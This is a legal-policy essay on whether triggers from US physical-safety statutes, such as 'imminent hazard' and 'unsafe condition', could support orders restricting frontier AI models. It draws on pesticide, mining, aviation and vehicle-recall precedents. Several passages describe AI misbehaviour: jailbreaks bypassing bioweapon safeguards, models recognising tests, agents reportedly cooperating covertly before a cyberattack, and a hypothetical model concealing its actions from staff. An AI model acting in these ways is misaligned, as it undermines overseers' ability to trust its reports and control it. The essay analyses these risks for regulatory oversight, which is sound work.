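# Can Legal Triggers Written for Physical Danger Cover the Risks of Frontier AI?

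## What are the four phrases, and which AI risks would they have to cover?

In United States safety law, a trigger is the finding that an official must make before using a power that a statute grants. The Secretary of Transportation, for example, must find an "imminent hazard" before taking a shipment of chemicals out of service without first hearing from the shipper. Other officials look for an "unsafe condition" in an aircraft, "adequate protection" of the public around a reactor, or an "unreasonable risk" from a chemical or a household product. The choice of a trigger for restricting or halting an AI model is now a practical matter. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power needs a trigger, and the four older phrases are obvious candidates.

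### Why the wording matters

Most government orders bind a company only after the agency has given notice and the company has answered. An emergency order takes effect before the company has had a full hearing. The hazardous materials chapter of Title 49 (Transportation) of the U.S. Code provides for both kinds, and its emergency power is a good example of how a trigger works.

The Secretary must determine, from an inspection, investigation, testing or research, that a violation or an "unsafe condition or practice" is an imminent hazard or is causing one. The Secretary may then restrict, prohibit, recall or take out of service whatever is creating the hazard, but only as far as necessary to abate it. The order must be in writing and describe the condition behind it. The company has 20 days to petition for review. If the review is not finished within 30 days of the petition, the order lapses,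 unless the Secretary determines in writing that the hazard continues.

A shipper who petitions on the first day can therefore lose a month of business before the finding is tested at a hearing. During that month, the trigger's wording is the main limit on what the official may do.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how tight that limit has to be in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A federal statute required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a surface mine at once if a violation created an immediate danger to the public or threatened imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind disasters like the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal-waste dam in West Virginia collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. A district court held the power unconstitutional, reasoning that the criteria left too much to the judgment of individual inspectors,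 who had issued one company three stop orders that later failed on appeal.

The Supreme Court disagreed. Due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away a significant property interest, but the Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. It upheld the mining power partly because the criteria were specific enough to control officials and reduce the risk of mistaken orders. It also listed looser wordings that had survived earlier challenges, such as "dangerous to health", so the constitutional bar is not especially high. A company can still argue that the facts do not fit the statute's wording, and an order against an AI model would be most vulnerable to that argument if the wording came from a statute about something else.

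### The four phrases

"Imminent hazard" comes from the law on transporting dangerous goods. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, dates from a 1975 statute and compares when the harm could occur with how long a formal proceeding would take.

The aviation phrase is "unsafe condition". Under *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the Federal Aviation Administration issues a legally enforceable rule when it finds such a condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance and thinks the condition is likely in others of the same design.

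The phrase "adequate protection" comes from nuclear power law. An applicant for a reactor license must give regulators the information they need in order to find that the reactor will adequately protect public health and safety. Congress enacted this requirement in 1954, and it is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

The phrase "unreasonable risk" appears in U.S. law on both chemicals and consumer products. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the section of the U.S. Code titled *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* directs the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate chemicals that present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury", according to the Congressional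 Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018).

These provisions give agencies different powers. The hazardous materials provision allows an order without a prior hearing. The aviation regulation leads to a rule, and the nuclear provision leads to a decision on a license. An unreasonable risk from a chemical also ordinarily leads to a rule. If the risk is also imminent, the emergency provisions for chemicals and consumer products, both in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, let the agency ask a federal court for a seizure or a recall. A legislator who borrowed one of the phrases for AI would still have to decide which power to attach to it.

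Congress and the agencies wrote none of the four phrases with AI models in mind. The statutes date from 1954 to 1976 and concern substances, machines and goods.

### The six parts of a trigger

Courts often apply old words to new things, so the age of a phrase does not determine what it covers. It is more useful to examine a trigger's parts. Every trigger has six, although a short phrase may leave some for an agency or a court to fill in.

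1. The kind of harm. For an emergency suit over a consumer product, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* counts only death, serious illness and severe personal injury. The hazardous materials definition also counts danger to property and the environment.
2. The size of the harm. The emergency provision for chemicals asks for injury that is "serious or widespread", so either severity or numbers will do.
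3. The probability of the harm. "Substantial likelihood" is the hazardous materials wording. Other triggers name no level at all.
4. Its closeness in time, or imminence. A trigger may demand that the harm itself be near, or only that the threat of harm be present now.
5. The thing that must be dangerous. In the older statutes this is a material, a product or a reactor. For AI it might be the model alone, the model together with the measures that restrain it, or the way a company runs it.
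6. The proof required. A hazardous materials inspector may remove a package from transport on an "objectively reasonable and articulable belief" that it may pose an imminent hazard. The Secretary, before issuing an emergency order, must determine that the hazard exists.

The contrast in the last item comes from a single section of one statute, which shows that a drafter can make fine adjustments to one part without changing the rest.

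### What there is to regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that a model can perform a wide variety of tasks in different settings. Laws often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

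Such a test is called a capability evaluation. Testers might give a model laboratory problems that a weapon maker would have to solve, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only a search engine. A model has a dangerous capability if it can do something that would allow grave harm, whether or not anyone has used that capability. Unlike incident reports, evaluations supply evidence before an accident. The 2026 safety report highlights both kinds of evidence, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous capability before release.

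Safeguards are the measures that keep a capability from causing harm. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model further (for instance, to refuse certain requests), monitor its use, control who has access to it, and evaluate it before release. Evaluation is better treated separately, since a test doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Security for the model's weights also belongs on the list, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

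How well safeguards work is a matter of degree. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often a single jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, succeeds when the attacker is seeking help with biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, a Google DeepMind model on which the company reported in November 2026, 6.2 percent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, which they may not be, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about 47 percent of the time. A trigger that depends on whether safeguards "can be bypassed" therefore needs to indicate how easily, and by whom.

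Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer did not intend. It differs from misuse because it can occur without an ill-meaning user. One form is deception, which here means behavior that gives the developer's staff a false picture of what the model has done, whether or not the model is conscious or malicious. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a recent case in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) cooperated covertly inside OpenAI before their July attack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

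### Latent, diffuse and non-physical risks

A latent risk exists now but has not yet produced harm. Physical safety law has plenty of experience with such risks. The dam at Buffalo Creek, for example, was a latent risk until it failed. A dangerous AI capability often causes harm only if someone decides to misuse it, and inspecting the model will not show whether anyone will. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

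Diffuse harm is spread across many people or events, and no single incident accounts for it. Non-physical harm, such as financial loss or loss of control over computer systems, is any harm other than death, injury or damage to tangible things. A risk can have some of these qualities without the others. The risk of a biological weapon is latent but physical. A wave of small billing errors is diffuse and non-physical, but the harm has already happened.

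### Three invented test cases

The three cases below are invented. Each isolates a different difficulty, and each is a test for every wording, old or new.

In the capable-model case, tests show that a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon and that a user can bypass its safeguards, but nobody has misused it. This evidence is stronger than what companies have reported. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out such help.

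The deceptive model is used only inside the company that developed it. Staff discover that it has hidden its actions from them, but no damage has resulted, unlike in the events at OpenAI.

The diffuse harm comes from a widely used model that makes small, separate mistakes, such as entering a wrong figure on a form or sending a payment twice. The mistakes cost 20 million users about 60 dollars each, or 1.2 billion dollars in total. Few of those users would complain about losing 60 dollars, and no single error would look like an emergency to a regulator.

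None of the cases covers what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, such as the effect of AI on the labor market, because halting one model would do little about them. Sorted by the six parts of a trigger, the facts of the three cases look like this:

| Part of the trigger | The capable model | The deceptive model | The diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Death and illness | Unclear; perhaps loss of control over computer systems | Financial loss |
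| Size | Possibly very many deaths | Unknown | 1.2 billion dollars, about 60 dollars a person |
| Probability | Depends on whether a person with the motive tries | Unknown | Certain; the losses have occurred |
| Closeness in time | No date, but possible whenever the model is available | No date | Already here |
| Dangerous thing | A capability with weak safeguards around it | A tendency in the model, and the access it has | Ordinary errors multiplied by wide use |
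| Available proof | Capability evaluations and safeguard tests | Company records of the concealment | Millions of small losses that someone must add up |

The deceptive model involves the most unknowns. Its developer knows what it did but may not know why, or what it would do with wider access. By contrast, an engineer who finds a crack in a dam can at least measure the water behind it and count the houses downstream.

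## Does "imminent hazard" require harm that is about to happen?

"Imminent hazard" has a looser meaning in the statutes than in everyday English, where it means a hazard that is about to strike. Neither the capable model nor the deceptive model would meet the everyday definition, because nobody can say when either would do harm. Two of the statutes measure imminence against the length of a legal proceeding, which may take more than a year. Courts interpreting a similar phrase have accepted threats whose effects lie decades away.

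### Four definitions compared

Federal law defines an imminent hazard separately for hazardous materials, pesticides and consumer products, and it defines an "imminent danger" for mines.

| Field | Likelihood | Harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous materials | "Substantial likelihood" that harm "may occur" | Death, serious illness, severe injury, or substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment | Before a formal proceeding could foreseeably end |
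| Pesticides | "Likely to result" | Unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, which includes people | From use during the cancellation proceeding |
| Consumer products | None stated | Death, serious illness or severe injury | "Imminent", with no definition |
| Mines | "Could reasonably be expected" | Death or serious physical harm | Before anyone can correct the condition |

The hazardous materials definition in the U.S. Code requires little certainty, only a substantial likelihood that harm *may* occur. The harm can also be a "substantial endangerment", so a danger that arises during the proceeding could qualify even if the injuries would come afterwards.

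Officials have applied this definition with little calculation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016) banned Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone from aircraft. Some of the phones had overheated or caught fire, and then some of the replacements did too. Samsung stopped production because it could not find the cause. The order gives neither the probability of a fire on a given flight nor a date by which a formal proceeding would end. The Department reasoned that a single fire could kill, especially in flight, and concluded that each phone brought aboard was an imminent hazard.

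As worded in the U.S. Code, the pesticide definition requires the use of the pesticide to fall within the time taken by cancellation, the formal process by which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ends a product's registration, or license. It does not say when the effects must appear.

In 2024, EPA issued an order against the weedkiller DCPA out of concern for pregnant women who worked in treated fields or were near them (Federal Register, 2024). Exposure could disrupt thyroid hormones in the fetus and impair the child's brain development. EPA considered the harm immediate because the exposures were probably happening already, even though the damage might not be obvious at birth.

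For consumer products, the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards* refers to an "imminent and unreasonable risk", where "imminent" describes the risk, not the injury. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to court, so a judge would decide what the word means.

The mining definition in the U.S. Code is the strictest, because it requires that harm be expected before someone can correct the condition. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over mine safety orders, applied it in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991). An inspector had ordered miners out because of poor visibility. The Commission canceled the order because a serious hazard that might cause harm later was not enough. The inspector needed an impending threat that justified immediate withdrawal.

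The mining definition would be awkward for AI because it depends on how long correction takes. If correction means taking a model off its servers, a company can do it in minutes, and hardly any harm would come before then. If it means retraining the model or building better safeguards, it could take months. A drafter who borrowed the definition would have to specify which kind of correction counts.

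These definitions use two ideas of imminence. One, which might be called the deadline test, requires that harm be likely before an ordinary proceeding could end. The other, the present-threat test, requires a threat that exists now, even if the harm will come much later.

### Harm before a proceeding could end

The leading case on whether the harm must be about to happen is *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 1972 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a nonprofit, asked EPA to suspend two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. EPA began proceedings to cancel their registrations in March 1971 but let sales continue in the meantime because it did not consider the danger imminent.

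At the time, the pesticide statute used the phrase "imminent hazard" without defining it. The court noted that cancellation would probably take more than a year, with advisory committees, objections and a public hearing. Suspension was meant to protect the public in the meantime. The court therefore warned EPA against restricting the phrase to "a concept of crisis". A hazard could qualify if serious harm was substantially likely during "the year or two" that the process would realistically take.

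They also compared suspension to a preliminary injunction, which a court grants after hearing both sides, rather than to an emergency restraining order issued within hours. The court returned the case to EPA because the agency had said it would weigh benefits against harm but then discussed only the harm. It did not order EPA to suspend the insecticides.

Later in 1972, Congress added the present definition, which is built on the same idea. In a later decision, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*, the D.C. Circuit recounted that EPA again declined to suspend aldrin and dieldrin in December 1972, that cancellation hearings started in August 1973, and that EPA gave notice of suspension only in August 1974. By then the proceeding had lasted more than three years, well beyond the "year or two" in the 1972 opinion.

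By 1974 the main concern was cancer. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the administrative judge who heard the suspension case found that 20, 30 or 40 years might pass before anyone could prove that a particular chemical causes cancer in humans. The D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension in 1975. Read literally, the 1972 opinion required serious harm to occur within the year or two of the proceeding, and hardly any of these cancers would have appeared by then. The suspension makes sense only if dangerous exposure during the proceeding counts as an imminent hazard, no matter when the illness appears.

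An imminent hazard is not always enough for an emergency order. Under the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, an EPA regulation, the agency must also find an emergency to suspend a pesticide without a hearing. If it finds only an imminent hazard, the manufacturer gets notice and can ask for a hearing before the suspension takes effect.

EPA first used that power in 1979, against the herbicides 2,4,5-T and Silvex. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied the deadline test to the power with a shorter period, considering whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. The DCPA order of 2024 was the first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, according to EPA (2024).

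Hazardous materials law has no such intermediate stage, and a finding of imminent hazard is enough for an immediate order.

### How the length of the proceeding changes the answer

The deadline test has an odd consequence when a risk is steady. Suppose the chance that someone gravely misuses the capable model is a constant 5 percent a year. (The figure is invented, and no one has a reliable one.) The probability of at least one grave misuse over *t* years is then 1 − 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>.

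| Length of the proceeding | Chance of grave misuse |
|---|---|
| 45 days (an assumed fast hearing) | 0.6 percent |
| 4 months (EPA's 2024 estimate for a suspension hearing) | 1.7 percent |
| 18 months (EPA's 2024 minimum for a cancellation hearing) | 7.4 percent |
| 40 months (aldrin and dieldrin, from the start of cancellation to the notice of suspension) | 16 percent |

The model is the same in every row, but an official who considered 5 percent a substantial likelihood, given the stakes, would find an imminent hazard if the ordinary proceeding took 18 months and not if it took 45 days.

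Much then depends on what "likely" means. If it means more probable than not, the yearly chance of misuse would have to be about 37 percent for an 18-month proceeding and over 99 percent for a 45-day one. Almost no rare catastrophe would qualify. The D.C. Circuit was more flexible in the pesticide cases, accepting that EPA should consider the size of the harm along with its likelihood. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is about 740 over 18 months and 63 over 45 days. Even the smaller number is serious, although the attack itself is unlikely.

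Tying the emergency power to the length of the proceeding makes some sense, because a shorter wait is less dangerous and gives the government less need to act before the hearing. But this works only if the ordinary proceeding can end in a restriction and has a lower threshold than the emergency power. Pesticide law meets both conditions, because EPA can cancel a registration without showing that the hazard is imminent. If an AI statute contained only an emergency power, the official would have no ordinary proceeding whose length could be used to judge imminence. If the ordinary proceeding also required an imminent hazard, a steady risk of 5 percent a year might never qualify, however long it lasted.

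The official also has to predict how long the proceeding will take, and the prediction is open to dispute. A Senate report quoted in *Dow* gave figures of 13 months to two and a half years for earlier pesticide proceedings. A developer would argue for the shortest plausible estimate, but would weaken that argument by then using every available delay in the hearing.

A drafter could avoid the prediction by putting a fixed period, such as one year, in the statute. The finding would then not depend on how busy the agency's judges were.

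### A threat that exists now

The present-threat test comes mainly from hazardous waste law, which uses the phrase "imminent and substantial endangerment". The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). In 1988 KFC Western found petroleum in the soil under one of its restaurants and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later it sued the former owners for the cost under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which allows private suits over waste that "may present" such an endangerment.

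The Court ruled unanimously against KFC Western because the soil was clean by the time the company sued, and it held that the statute does not cover a danger that has passed. Its opinion supports two readings of "imminent". It first wrote, using a 1934 dictionary's definition, that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens "to occur immediately". It then agreed with a lower court that the threat must be "present now", although people may not feel its impact until later.

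The two sentences are consistent if the danger must be immediate but the injury need not be. Ten years later, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, said so directly in *Maine Peoples v. Holtrachem* (2006), an environmental group's suit against the chemical company Mallinckrodt. The judges gave the example of a carcinogen released today that may cause cancer in twenty years, which they considered a near-term threat. The court allowed such suits where there is a "reasonable prospect" of a serious near-term threat, and it noted that four other appeals courts had read the statute in much the same way for two decades.

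A developer would have good grounds to resist extending these cases to "imminent hazard". The waste statute says "may present", which lowers the certainty required, and "endangerment" means a danger rather than an injury. The hazardous materials and pesticide definitions set their own time limits, which a court would have to apply. Finally, *Meghrig* concerned a past danger, so the Court did not need to decide how far off a future impact could be.

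The waste cases would be more persuasive where a statute leaves "imminent" undefined, as the consumer product provision does, but even there the developer could quote the dictionary sentence. A drafter would be safer writing the present-threat test into the statute, much as the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would by referring to a "present or impending" risk.

### The capable model and the criminal's choice

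The capable model meets the present-threat test fairly easily because it already has the dangerous capability, its safeguards are weak, and anyone with access could try to use it to help build a weapon today.

Under the deadline test, the government would have to estimate how likely such an attempt is to succeed before the proceeding ends. Suppose 100 people a year try and each has a one in 2,000 chance of causing grave harm. The yearly chance of at least one success is just under 5 percent. Capability evaluations and safeguard tests help estimate the odds of success but not the number of people who try, and a person who gets help from the model may still fail in the laboratory.

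The developer's best argument is that the model causes no harm until a criminal chooses to use it. Waste in the ground can spread without anyone's decision, and the carcinogen in the First Circuit's example has already escaped. A biological attack requires someone who wants to kill, gets past the safeguards, obtains materials and finishes the work. The developer might say that if the possibility of such a choice made a hazard imminent, a gun shop or a chemistry library would be an imminent hazard too.

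Safety agencies already take future human choices into account. EPA issued its order against DCPA even though the manufacturer, AMVAC, had voluntarily stopped selling the product and every new exposure would have depended on someone's decision. EPA explained in its Federal Register order that growers could still lawfully spray the supplies they had, and that AMVAC could resume sales at any time.

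EPA had taken a similar view in 1971, writing that it could declare an imminent hazard at any point in a "chain of events" that might end in harm. The D.C. Circuit quoted that passage in 1972 without criticizing it.

The comparison with pesticides is imperfect because biological attacks are rare, while spraying a field is lawful and routine. EPA could be nearly certain that some growers would spray. A capable model can still meet the definition even though a criminal must choose to misuse it, but that choice makes harm less likely, perhaps much less. Under the deadline test, a court might reasonably find that the government had not shown a substantial likelihood of harm.

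The objection is much weaker against the present-threat test. If the developer repaired the safeguards, most of the threat would disappear even if criminals wanted the same things, so the danger depends at least partly on the present state of the product. The library is also a poor comparison if evaluations have shown that the model adds to the danger.

How the official describes the harm also matters. Suppose that a novice gets the model's help in the third month of an 18-month proceeding and needs two more years to finish the weapon. No one will have died before the proceeding ends, so the government would lose under a definition limited to deaths and injuries within that period. It has a better argument under the hazardous materials wording, because a person equipped to build such a weapon is arguably a "substantial endangerment to health" long before an attack.

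### The deceptive model

The deceptive model is a much weaker case under either test. To apply the deadline test, the official needs some idea of what harm might occur and how often. The developer's records show only that the model hid its actions, so the official has no yearly figure to use in the calculation.

The Samsung order shows that an official need not know the cause of a danger before acting, which might help the government. But the U.S. Department of Transportation knew what the danger was. Phones had overheated, and the consequences of a fire on an aircraft were easy to predict. An official dealing with the deceptive model has evidence of concealment but not of what it might lead to.

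Even under the present-threat test, a court could accept that the model's tendency to deceive exists now and still ask what harm it threatens. An official would have a stronger case if the model could, for example, change the security settings on the developer's own servers, because the possible damage would then be specific. Without a fact like that, the order would rest on a serious worry about the future, which was not enough in the Utah Power & Light case.

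The developer might also promise to keep the model switched off. EPA gave little weight to AMVAC's promise, partly because growers already had the product. The developer's promise would be easier to keep because every copy of the model is inside one company. But the developer could withdraw the promise at any time, and an official might have no way to check that the model was off.

Mining law has a separate procedure that suits these facts better. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector must issue a notice to the operator after finding conditions that have "not yet resulted in an imminent danger" if existing technology cannot effectively correct them and no one can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to an imminent danger. The Secretary of Labor then makes a decision after further investigation.

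A developer that could neither reliably remove its model's tendency to deceive nor predict what the model would do next would be in much the same position as that mine operator. An official using a similar procedure for AI would not have to predict when harm would occur or how likely it was. The notice starts an investigation but does not by itself stop work, so the government would need another finding to restrict the model in the meantime.

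## Can a model's hidden flaw count as an "unsafe condition"?

The mining notice depends on the state of the mine on the day of the inspection, and "unsafe condition" works in much the same way. An official must show that a thing, or the way someone operates it, is dangerous now, but need not show that harm is under way. A cracked rail is unsafe before any train crosses it. The phrase is attractive for AI because the available evidence often concerns what a model is like rather than what it has done to anyone. But the transport statutes that allow orders without a hearing add a second requirement.

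### Aircraft, railways and pipelines

To issue an airworthiness directive under Part 39 of its aviation rules, the FAA needs to find only that one product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design, the approved specification for that model of aircraft. The regulation doesn't specify how probable the harm must be or how soon it must occur. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a review board decides whether a domestic product has an unsafe condition, and the agency typically publishes a proposed rule before the final one. The FAA can also adopt a directive before taking comments, but general administrative law requires good cause for skipping the usual notice.

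For railways, the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* lets the Secretary of Transportation impose restrictions immediately. The Secretary must first find that an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, has led to an "emergency situation" in which people could be killed or hurt, or the environment seriously damaged. The order must describe the condition and explain how the railway can obtain relief.

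Congress gave the Secretary a similar power over pipelines in 2016. Under *Pipeline Safety*, a rule from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the unsafe condition or practice must pose an imminent hazard to public health and safety or to the environment. The hazardous materials statute has the same structure.

In these emergency powers, "unsafe condition" describes the problem, and the second requirement establishes that it is urgent. "Unsafe condition" alone would be a suitable trigger for an ordinary rule or a repair order. A bill that used it alone to trigger an emergency order would go further than the railway and pipeline statutes do.

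### The Jeep recall

The closest precedent for software comes from cars. In January 2014, an outside firm testing the security of Fiat Chrysler's vehicles found that some of their radios had an open communications port, which accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. According to a chronology by FCA US (2015), the group's American company, improvements reached new vehicles in July 2014. FCA US released the update for older vehicles only in July 2015, as a "product improvement".

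On July 20, 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received a report from researchers who had taken remote control of a Jeep and could affect its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. The next day, a magazine published the story and NHTSA asked FCA US to issue a safety recall. The company agreed on July 23. By then the cellular provider had blocked the port on its network, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by the owners. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,416,903 vehicles.

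There had been no known attack outside research. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an investigation of the recall on July 24, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only entry in its failure summary is the researchers' demonstration. NHTSA's closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 reports of suspected hacking, none of which the agency confirmed. Of those reports, 26 were made after the magazine article.

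NHTSA obtained a recall of 1.4 million vehicles over a flaw that had hurt nobody, but the case is weak legal authority. FCA US decided that the vulnerability was not a "Defect" under the vehicle safety statute and called the recall a precaution. The company added in its recall report that an attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. NHTSA had requested the recall rather than ordering it, so it never had to prove its view to a court. Before ordering a recall, it would have had to let the company argue that there was no defect.

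### NHTSA's 2016 guidance

The following spring, NHTSA (2016) wrote in a proposed enforcement bulletin that a vulnerability is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and that it can do so before anyone has documented an attack, because hackers will foreseeably try to exploit it. The proposal's five factors for judging the risk apply fairly well to the capable model.

| Factor | NHTSA's examples | The capable model |
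|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | Less than a day, three months, more than six months | Counted from the test that revealed the weakness |
| Expertise needed | A layman's or an expert's | Little biology, but perhaps some skill at bypassing safeguards |
| Knowledge of the system | Public, or sensitive and restricted | The weights are secret, but bypass methods may circulate |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or very narrow | Open whenever the model is available |
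| Equipment needed | Standard or highly specialized | A computer to get the help, a laboratory to use it |

The capable model looks worse than the Jeep on the expertise an attacker needs, since the danger is that it helps novices, but better on the equipment needed, since a biological attack takes more than a computer. NHTSA would also have considered the severity of the harm, and it wrote that a low frequency may carry less weight if the threatened harm is substantial.

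These five factors come from a draft and never became final guidance. After some commenters asked for more review of software and cybersecurity, NHTSA (2016) limited the final version, Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, to automated safety technologies, including self-driving cars. It left cybersecurity to later guidance but maintained that it had authority over the subject.

The final bulletin's list is more general. NHTSA considers the component or system involved, the likelihood, potential frequency and severity of a hazard, any known engineering or root cause, and other relevant factors. The bulletin also keeps the proposal's most useful point about hidden flaws, that software can be defective without ever having failed if the cause of the problem is known. If the cause is unknown, NHTSA relies on the number of failures in the performance record. A recall still requires the defect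 to pose an unreasonable risk, a phrase courts have interpreted in a series of vehicle cases.

The bulletin still appears to be current guidance, although by its own terms it lacks the force of law. NHTSA listed it among its guidance documents in November 2025, and the Department of Transportation's website still carried NHTSA's notice of it in June 2026, with no sign of withdrawal. Any use of it would now have to comply with the Department's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which reinstated procedural reforms for guidance and enforcement that the Department had rescinded in 2021.

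The bulletin does not seem to have settled much in practice. *DOT Regulatory Outlook*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Honigman, treats it as an open question whether NHTSA will explain how it analyzes possible defects in self-driving systems. The firm found NHTSA's position ambiguous because many of the agency's investigations concern driving behavior instead of failed components.

### Behavior as a defect

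That ambiguity may help an AI regulator, since a model's flaws are also more often behaviors than broken parts. Some recent recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, show how a company can describe a behavior as a defect.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software had classified the car as being in the bus's way. The feature behind this already existed, but the behavior appeared only after an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It finished installing a correction on November 17 and decided on December 2 to conduct a recall.

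Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. It attributes the behavior to a failure to recognize the zones, "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, or both. A wrong priority is quite close to the defect an official would have to describe in a misaligned model.

NHTSA has used similar language. In a letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described repeated interference with ambulances, firefighters and police, and called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency". The agency demanded solutions but did not declare a defect.

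These examples have limits as precedents. Waymo reported the defects itself, so nobody tested its descriptions of them in court. The cars had also already made driving errors on public roads, where everyone knows that a driver must wait for a school bus.

### What is the "condition" of a model?

An official writing an order against an AI model would have to say what condition makes the model unsafe. That condition largely determines what the developer must fix, and there are at least four candidates.

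The unsafe condition could be the model's weights, because they contain the dangerous capability. An order on that basis could cover every copy, including stolen ones, though it would be hard to enforce against a thief. But the developer could comply only by retraining the model or deleting it. This definition is also too broad, because much of the biology that would help a weapon maker would also help a vaccine researcher, and a model with that knowledge would be "unsafe" no matter how well its developer guarded it.

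The capable model's unsafe condition is better described as missing or weak safeguards. As with the open port in the Jeep, testers can demonstrate the weakness and the developer can try to repair it. The order could state which kind of request gets through and how much effort that takes, but it would do nothing about a stolen copy.

The railway and pipeline provisions refer to an unsafe "condition or practice", so they could also cover how a company deploys a model, such as giving it unsupervised access to important computer systems. The same model might be acceptable with read-only access to a few files but dangerous with control of a company's servers. The railway statute also refers to a *combination* of conditions and practices, which fits this case especially well because neither the model nor its access has to be unsafe alone.

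The last candidate is a tendency, such as a tendency to deceive. The Waymo recalls give some support for treating a pattern of behavior as a software defect. But a tendency is the hardest of the four to establish, because the official must infer it from a limited number of episodes.

The diffuse harm is easier to classify as a condition, because the model's mistakes have already happened in large numbers, and in vehicle law a "significant number of failures" only has to be more than trivial. But the railway emergency power covers death, injury and significant environmental harm, so it would not cover a purely financial loss.

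### The deceptive model

Suppose the official calls the deceptive model's tendency to hide its actions an unsafe condition. The developer does not know the cause, so an official following NHTSA's approach would have to rely on the record of failures. If the company's logs show 12 concealments in 50,000 tasks (both figures are invented), the rate is 0.024 percent. Even that rate could be significant, because NHTSA also considers how severe a failure is and how important the component is to safety. The official would still have to explain what makes the concealment unsafe, because the count measures only how often it happens.

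A more promising approach is to describe the model together with the work it does. A railway signal that occasionally shows green when the track ahead is occupied is unsafe even if no trains have collided, because drivers rely on it. The developer's staff are in a similar position if they rely on the model's own reports to supervise its work on the company's servers. The unsafe condition is then a model that has access to the servers and whose reports staff cannot trust. The official can prove this from the company's records without knowing the model's goal.

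This description also allows a limited remedy. The developer could take away the model's access to the servers, or have people check its work against logs the model cannot alter. It would not have to prove that it had removed the tendency itself.

The developer could reply that a signal has one function and everyone knows what happens when it fails, whereas its model may have hidden something trivial, such as a skipped step in an internal test. If the model has no access to anything important, calling it unsafe would be hard to justify. The argument therefore covers only some deceptive models, depending mostly on what they can do without anyone noticing.

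Even a regulator with extensive access to the model would find it difficult to issue an emergency order under the railway and pipeline wordings, because nobody can say what damage is likely. The term "unsafe condition" could support something like an airworthiness directive, requiring the developer to correct the problem, but the evidence so far would not justify issuing one without the usual notice.

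### Where the comparison fails

In this area of law, an aircraft's type design gives engineers an approved description to compare the aircraft with and identifies other aircraft that may share the problem. Affected AI models are easier to identify, because exact copies have the same weights, although their safeguards and access may differ. However, AI models have no approved description to be compared with. A developer's own account of how its model should behave might serve as one, but the developer can rewrite it at any time.

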